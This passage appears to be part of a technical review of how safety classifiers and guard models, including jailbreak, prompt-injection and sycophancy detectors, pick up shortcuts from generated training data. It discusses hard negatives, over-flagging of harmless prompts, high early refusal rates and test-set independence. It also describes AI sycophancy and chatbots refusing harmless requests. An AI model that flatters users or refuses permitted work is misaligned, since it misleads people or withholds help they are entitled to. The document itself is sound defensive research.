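The researchers also chose their thresholds by weighting false positives on ordinary prompts at 50, missed attacks at 5 and false positives on borderline negatives at 2. They accept flagging some harmless questions about security if ordinary users are almost never affected. A high false positive rate on borderline negatives can therefore be partly deliberate.

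A stress test is more useful for predicting errors on the same kind of text in real use. How much those errors matter depends on how common that kind of text is.

### False alarms when positives are rare

The following numbers are invented. A company checks 100,000 messages, 100 of which are positive. Its classifier has 90% recall and flags 0.1% of ordinary negatives. In the first case, all the negatives are ordinary. In the second, 2% of the messages are borderline negatives, and the classifier flags 40% of those.

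| | Messages, first case | Flagged | Messages, second case | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positives | 100 | 90 | 100 | 90 |
| Ordinary negatives | 99,900 | 100 | 97,900 | 98 |
| Borderline negatives | 0 | 0 | 2,000 | 800 |
| Precision | | 47% | | 9% |

The borderline negatives are only 2% of the traffic, but they cause about 89% of the false alarms. Accuracy falls only from 99.9% to 99.1%, and the false-positive rate over all negatives is 0.9%, which many developers would consider good.

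Some of the invented figures are close to measured ones. The Gemini probe from the automated search flagged 0.1% of ordinary short prompts and caught 90% of short attacks. It flagged 5.4% of borderline negatives, compared with the invented 40%, and using the measured rate in the second case would give a precision of about 30%. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe, with a recall of 43% and a false-positive rate of 1%, would catch 43 of the 100 positives and raise about 1,000 false alarms, for a precision of 4%. The language model with a recall of 55% would reach a precision of only 5%. McKenzie and colleagues therefore propose using probes as a first filter that passes uncertain cases to a more compute-intensive classifier, so a false alarm leads only to a second check.

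When positives are this rare, a developer can detect the problem without labelling a large sample. In the second case, the classifier flags 988 of the 100,000 messages. If the developer is confident that there are no more than 200 positives, at least 788 of the flags must be false. A developer who read 100 of the flagged messages would find about 81 borderline negatives, which would probably make the cue obvious.

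Missed positives are much harder to find this way. In the example, the 10 positives the classifier misses are among the 99,012 messages it did not flag, so a developer would have to read about 10,000 of those messages to find one. A stress test on borderline positives, such as sycophantic replies with a cool tone, is a more practical way to look for these errors.

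## Training changes meant to remove the shortcut, and what they show

A developer whose sycophancy detector flags warm honest replies can add such replies to the training data as hard negatives and retrain it. If the retrained detector flags fewer new warm honest replies, the original was probably relying on warmth. But extra honest replies of any kind can make a detector flag less often, so the developer also needs to train a control detector, adding the same number of cool-toned honest replies instead of warm ones. The figures below are invented, and the first row shows the earlier detector that relied partly on warmth.

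| Added to the training data | Warm honest replies flagged | Cool honest replies flagged | Cool sycophantic replies missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 3% | 45% |
| 1,000 cool honest replies | 27% | 2% | 49% |
| 1,000 warm honest replies | 8% | 3% | 41% |

The two additions have the same size and label, so the gap between 27% and 8% must come from tone or some other difference between the two sets. Published studies rarely include this control. They usually remove one part of a training recipe and measure the effect, but that part often contains several components.

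### Written lists of harmful and harmless topics

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic trained classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers start with a "constitution" made up of a harmful list and a harmless list. For chemical weapons, the harmful list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the harmless list includes explaining high-school chemistry. A language model that has not been trained to refuse requests writes queries for the entries on both lists, then answers them. The researchers translate and paraphrase these texts or combine them with known jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its rules. They also include a fixed pool of ordinary harmless text in the training data.

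To test the harmless list, the researchers kept the fixed pool but trained classifiers without the text generated from the list. Including that text improved robustness by over 40%. Robustness here means the share of jailbreak attempts the classifier catches, so the result is about recall and only indirectly about false positives.

Sharma and colleagues set the classifier's threshold so that the share of harmless prompts it flags stays below fixed limits. Some of the harmless prompts come from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. A classifier that gives these prompts high scores needs a high threshold, which makes it miss more attacks. The classifier is therefore probably more robust because it separates attacks from borderline negatives better, but the ablation does not directly measure errors on borderline negatives.

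The ablation also doesn't show why the harmless list helped, because it removed two possible benefits at once. The list may have shown the classifier where the boundary between topics lies, or it may simply have put the generator's style into both classes. Without it, nearly all the generated queries would be harmful and most harmless queries would come from the pool, so the generator's style would predict the label.

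In a second ablation, the researchers divided the generated harmless data into harmless chemistry, harmless text on other subjects, and harmful requests on other subjects, which this classifier is not meant to block. Removing any one group clearly reduced performance, especially for the classifier that reads the chatbot's output. This suggests that style is not the only factor, since the two remaining groups should have supplied enough generated negatives. Borderline negatives don't seem to be the only factor either, since removing harmless text on other subjects also hurt performance. Some of the drop may come from the smaller training set, because more data generally helped.

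The first version of the system refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service. An improved version, aimed only at chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations. On the original, wider set of topics, the improved method had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%. The researchers had considerably expanded the harmless list between versions, but they had also recalibrated the thresholds, changed the augmentation and switched to a smaller model, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the list.

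False positives were much more common on some text close to the forbidden topic.

| Harmless text | Share that the improved classifiers blocked |
|---|---|
| Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% |
| Chemistry conversations from WildChat, a public collection | 3.4% |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU | 1.5% |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a harder exam | 26% |

The first two figures exclude the chatbot's own refusals. Larger classifiers generally flagged fewer of the exam questions at the same level of robustness, so Sharma and colleagues think the smaller ones lack the knowledge to judge difficult chemistry. They may be right, but a small classifier might also treat dense technical vocabulary as a cue for weapons, and a larger one might rely on that cue less. This result does not distinguish between the two explanations.

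Preliminary experiments came closer to a direct test. When a classifier refused too often on a harmless topic, the researchers added that topic to the harmless list and retrained the classifier. False positives fell, but the researchers give no figures.

Classifiers did best when the researchers started with a model that had no chatbot training. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the other models had already learned a broader idea of harm from safety training, for example that all discussion of explosives is harmful. If so, a shortcut can come from the starting weights as well as from the generated data.

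### A harmless mirror for every harmful category

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, extends this approach to 29 areas of harm and uses hard negatives much more systematically. The developers divided each area into narrow subcategories. For each subcategory, they listed the words that harmful and harmless requests share and the harmless uses that a classifier would most easily mistake for harmful ones. For the use of accelerants in arson, the shared words include "ignition point", and the harmless uses include fire investigation and lighting a campfire. A language model then writes a harmful request together with a harmless one that has the same topic and similar vocabulary but a different intent.

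The resulting dataset has about 1.26 million prompts. Of these, 35.0% are harmful, 47.9% are harmless but near a harmful category, and 17.2% are ordinary harmless prompts. Nearly three quarters of the negatives are therefore hard negatives.

The developers report that the smaller of the two models, with 0.8 billion parameters, had an average false-positive rate of 4.3% on public English benchmarks and missed 9.5% of harmful prompts. For the larger model, they give a false-positive rate of 3.5% in one place and 4.7% in another. They reviewed many of the errors against their own written rules and concluded that wrong benchmark labels explained only 3% of the false positives, so the guard does flag some harmless prompts.

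No ablation isolates the effect of pairing. Doing so would require training a second model on equally many hard negatives without matched partners. The low rate could come from the pairing, the number of hard negatives, the underlying language model or familiarity with the tests.

The developers used the training portions of four of their seven benchmarks as examples of style and as hard negatives. The larger model's two biggest leads over competing guards were on two of those four, ToxicChat and WildGuardTest. The developers attribute these leads to the model not relying on keywords, but its familiarity with the benchmarks is a serious possible explanation. Familiarity does not explain everything, because on Aegis, another of the four, the model did worse than several competitors. On PolyGuardPrompts, a multilingual test, the smaller model flagged 22.1% of harmless English prompts, about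 five times its headline false-positive rate.

### Artefacts that appeared during generation

The generator used to build HaloGuard's data tended to write prompts about one length band longer than the developers requested. They compensated by adjusting the requested lengths and protecting very short prompts. They do not report whether the drift affected both classes equally. If it did, length would not have predicted the label.

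They also found that generated prompts were too grammatical, explicit and uniform. To avoid this, they gave the generator a real prompt to imitate for each pair, so that both members would have a similar style.

Translation produced the clearest shortcut. In an early version, the developers translated only the harmful prompts, so the guard learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. The developers then translated harmless prompts as well. The table shows the smaller model's false-positive rates after this change.

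| Language in the test | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|
| English | 22.1% |
| Ten other European languages | 16.2% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5% |
| Arabic | 22.9% |
| Hindi | 68.5% |
| Thai | 62.7% |

The averages fit the 17 languages of PolyGuardPrompts, which include only one Indic and one Southeast Asian language, though *HaloGuard 1.0* presents the last two rows as results for those groups. Compared with English on the same test, the guard flags too much only in Hindi and Thai. The report concludes that it does so in every language other than English, but it compares each row with an English rate of 4.3% from other benchmarks. Non-Latin script alone no longer seems to trigger the guard, although the report gives no rates from before the change.

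Harmful prompts make up a larger share of the Indic data (28.7%) and the Southeast Asian data (30.1%) than of the Chinese, Japanese and Korean data (25.4%). These figures, which come from the developers, contradict their explanation that the errors in Hindi and Thai are due to a shortage of harmful examples in those language groups, which they call the thinnest in the dataset.

The mirrors may contain a cue of their own. Each takes a legitimate angle, such as law, history or journalism, and its specification names four to six real statutes, court cases, agencies or similar items. If these names carry over into the prompts, both prompts in a pair could contain the word "accelerant" but differ in how scholarly they sound. The developers apply educational and research pretexts to both classes, which should weaken this cue. A word-count classifier trained on the pairs would show how much of it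 remains.

### Checking the labels of borderline examples

A hard negative with the wrong label teaches the classifier to pass a real positive. *BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) uses a debate between language models to check labels. A generator writes an example near the boundary for a randomly chosen label. One model, the advocate, always argues for that label, while a panel of judges considers the arguments over several rounds. The pipeline accepts the example only if all the judges agree with the label. Otherwise, the generator revises the example in response to their objections.

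Mazza and Levi report that both the debate and the method for varying the examples were critical in their ablations. But the debate addresses wrong labels, not cues, and it can also make examples easier. In one published case, the rule was about users who repeat the same message. The generator wrote three similar questions about betting, two of them with opposite meanings, and labelled the conversation as not excessively repetitive. One judge objected that the questions were rephrasings of one another. The revised version replaced one of the three with an unrelated question, which settled the dispute by moving the example away from the boundary.

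The BARRED classifiers also show how much the choice of test set matters. The next table compares accuracy on human-curated test sets with accuracy on pipeline-generated ones. "Fine-tuned" is GPT-4.1-nano after training on the generated data, and GPT-4.1 was not trained on that data.

| Task | Fine-tuned, human test | Fine-tuned, generated test | GPT-4.1, human test | GPT-4.1, generated test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
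| Repeated messages | 96% | 93% | 90% | 90% |
| Privacy | 87% | 98% | 82% | 97% |
| Plans written by an AI agent | 93% | 98% | 80% | 58% |
| Health regulation | 89% | 99% | 85% | 97% |

On privacy and health, the generated test was easier for both GPT-4.1 and the fine-tuned model, so training on the same generator's text cannot be the main reason it was easier. On the agent's plans, the generated test was much harder for GPT-4.1 but easier for the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned model may have learned the rules for plans better, or it may have learned how the generator writes violations.

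The original human test data for the plans also contained an artefact. All 112 faulty plans had the same fault, a missing closing tag, so a classifier could have scored perfectly by checking for the tag. Mazza and Levi put the tag back and had a person introduce various other faults.

### Removing traces of the generator

In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) built training sets for two guard classifiers at JPMorgan Chase, one to catch prompt injections and one to catch off-topic questions. The positive training examples were all generated and the negatives were all real user queries, so any trace of the generator predicted the label perfectly.

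A second language model, the discriminator, is used to reduce these traces. It receives one real and one generated query, and has to identify which is which and explain why. Another model summarises the explanations and rewrites the generator's prompt to avoid the features that marked its queries as generated. The process repeats until further changes stop helping or it reaches a set limit.

For the ablation, Lakara and colleagues compared this with a single pass through the generator, using the same amounts of data. The test sets contained only real, human-labelled queries. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes.

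| Guard | Macro F1, single pass | Macro F1, full process | Accuracy, single pass | Accuracy, full process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 0.86 | 0.92 | 92% | 95% |
| Off-topic questions | 0.45 | 0.66 | 73% | 76% |

A guard that learned "generated text is unsafe" would pass almost everything in these tests, because all their text is real. The single-pass guard for off-topic questions behaved much like that. On the off-topic test, a guard that flagged nothing would have scored about 0.44 on macro F1 and 77% on accuracy. Removing traces of the generator raised macro F1 considerably, which is good evidence that those traces mattered. The size of their effect is uncertain, because the rewriting probably also improved the content of the queries and the off-topic test had only 46 positives.

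The discriminator had a similar problem. When the researchers also let the process rewrite the discriminator's prompt, the discriminator gradually switched from judging whether queries were real to judging whether they were harmful. In this data, the two questions have the same answer. The researchers therefore kept the discriminator's prompt fixed.

### Real positives, varied styles and invariant training

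Adding real positives is a more direct way to break the link between source and label, but a few may not be enough. If a developer added 20 real injections to Fence's 500 real harmless queries, 96% of the real texts would still be harmless. McKenzie and colleagues' probes improved clearly with only 32 labelled messages from the outside datasets, but those messages also introduced new topics and formats, so the improvement does not show that they stopped the probes from relying on a particular cue.

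Asking the generator for more varied styles takes less work, but it helps only if each style is equally common in both classes. If the prompt doesn't specify a tone, the generator will probably still make most sycophantic replies warm. The developer can draw a tone at random for each reply, regardless of its label, and then check that the reply has that tone. HaloGuard's use of real prompts as style models is a version of this idea, but its developers did not test that step separately.

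Invariant risk minimisation changes the training objective instead of the text. The developer divides the data into "environments" in which the cue predicts the label to different degrees. Training penalises the classifier if the best final-layer weights differ between environments.

Suppose one prompt makes 95% of sycophantic replies and 5% of honest ones warm, while another makes 70% of sycophantic replies and 30% of honest ones warm. With equal class sizes, a warm reply is sycophantic 95% of the time in the first environment and 70% of the time in the second. A reply that goes along with a false claim is sycophantic in both, so the penalty favours classifying by agreement with false claims over classifying by warmth. If both prompts produced the same 95-to-5 split, the penalty would not discourage the classifier from relying on warmth. Two prompts for the same generator could easily produce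 matching splits, and none of the studies above tested the method on generated text.

### Hard negatives with a style of their own

All of these remedies except adding real positives depend on generated text, and generated hard negatives can introduce a new cue. A detector might learn to recognise them by how they are written and still treat other warm, honest replies as sycophantic. The most detailed evidence comes from retrieval, the task of finding documents that answer a query.

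During training, a retriever receives a query, a document that answers it and several that do not, and learns to rate the answering document as most similar to the query. Developers usually find the others, called mined negatives, by searching a collection for real documents that look relevant but do not answer the query. In *When Hard Negatives Hurt*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared mined negatives with negatives written by a language model.

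The researchers took 2,000 queries from a Chinese search dataset, with 15 mined and three generated negatives for each. An embedding model turned every text into a vector, and an algorithm grouped similar vectors into clusters. About 24% of the generated negatives fell into clusters that contained only generated negatives. The queries, correct documents and mined negatives did not form separate clusters in this way. Of the generated negatives in the isolated clusters, 89% were generic, encyclopaedic text, compared with 64% of the other generated negatives. The isolated negatives also showed strong template patterns.

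The queries that had an isolated negative varied between runs. Zhang and colleagues ran the generation three times, and 1,085 queries had one in at least one run, but only 281 had one in all three.

They then trained retrievers on four datasets. The scores are NDCG@10 (maximum 100), which measures how well a retriever ranks its top ten results.

| Negatives used in training | mMARCO-zh | HotpotQA | NQ | TriviaQA |
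|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random documents | 66.5 | 54.5 | 76.7 | 53.6 |
| Mined | 68.8 | 55.9 | 77.2 | 56.8 |
| Generated with a simple prompt | 0.0 | 6.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Generated with an improved prompt | 34.6 | 11.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Mined, plus generated with a simple prompt | 69.3 | 55.4 | 74.3 | 53.2 |

When all the negatives were generated, the retriever could succeed in training by telling generated text from real text. That rule is useless for searching a collection of real documents, and these retrievers did far worse than those trained on random negatives. They apparently also had fewer negatives per query, but that could hardly explain scores of zero.

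For the improved prompt, the language model first lists the requirements that the correct document meets. It then writes a document that breaks one of them, such as by describing the wrong year, and imitates the style of real documents from the collection. This reduced the share of isolated negatives from 24% to 3%, yet training on these negatives alone still failed completely on NQ and TriviaQA. The generated text still had a recognisable style, which a developer could have missed by checking only for separate clusters.

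Mixing generated and mined negatives reduced the harm but did not eliminate it. Adding three simple generated negatives to 15 mined ones still lowered the score on three of the four datasets. Early in training, a generated negative had about 1.3 times the influence of a mined one, but by the end it had less than 1/200 of the mined one's influence. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the retriever had learned to recognise where the negatives came from. The lower scores support this, because if the retriever had rejected the generated negatives for a good reason, such as their generic text, adding them should not have done harm.

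### Two remedies tested separately

Zhang and colleagues also added a training penalty to make the two sources harder to tell apart by their similarity to the query. On TriviaQA, they tested the improved prompt and the penalty separately and together. All four retrievers also used mined negatives. Using mined negatives alone gave a score of 56.8.

| | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
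| Simple prompt | 53.2 | 57.1 |
| Improved prompt | 57.6 | 59.0 |

This is the cleanest ablation among these studies because both cells of the first row use the same generated texts, so the gain of about four points must come from how the retriever used them. This suggests that some of the damage came from a shortcut, not just from poor content. However, the result covers only one dataset, and the 1.4-point gap in the second row is small enough that it could be partly chance.

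As written, the first term of the penalty favours equal similarities among the generated negatives for a query, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as spreading them over a range of similarities. The second term keeps their combined weight in proportion to their number, so the retriever cannot push them all far away from the query. The second term may account for most of the penalty's effect.

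The collapse to zero occurred in a retriever, not a text classifier, and it depended on all the negatives being generated and all the positives being real. In the sycophancy data, the generator writes both classes, but a developer will usually write a separate prompt for hard negatives, and that prompt may leave its own trace in the replies. For example, if most of the added warm, honest replies began with "I love your curiosity", the detector could learn to pass replies with that opening.

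### Testing with text from another route

A test set made with the same prompt as the hard negatives would hide this failure. Suppose that before retraining, a detector flags 30% of warm honest replies, whether they were generated with that prompt or written by people. After retraining, it flags 2% of new replies from the prompt but 26% of those written by people. Tested only on the generated replies, the remedy would seem to have worked, even though it did very little for the human-written ones. PIGuard fits this pattern, since its retraining lowered false positives far more on a test set made by the same generator than on other harmless text.

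Keeping examples related to the training data out of the test set is necessary but not enough to rule out a shortcut. HaloGuard's developers put each harmful prompt, its mirror and all their translations in the same split, so the model is never tested on one member of a pair after training on the other. But thousands of unrelated pairs can still share a style if they come from the same pipeline.

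The test items therefore need to come from people, or at least from a different model and prompts than the training data did. Lakara and colleagues tested only on real queries. For positives, Sharma and colleagues tested on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from the training augmentation. A sycophancy detector needs to be tested on both warm, honest replies (negatives) and cool, sycophantic ones (positives).

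A developer can check how independent the test is by training a simple classifier to distinguish the test's warm honest replies from the hard negatives used in training. If that classifier does no better than chance, the two sets probably look alike, and a good score on the test is little evidence of how the detector will do on other text. The test also becomes less independent once a developer reads the detector's errors on it and writes new hard negatives to fix them. Later scores on that test will be too optimistic, so the next version of the detector needs a new test set.
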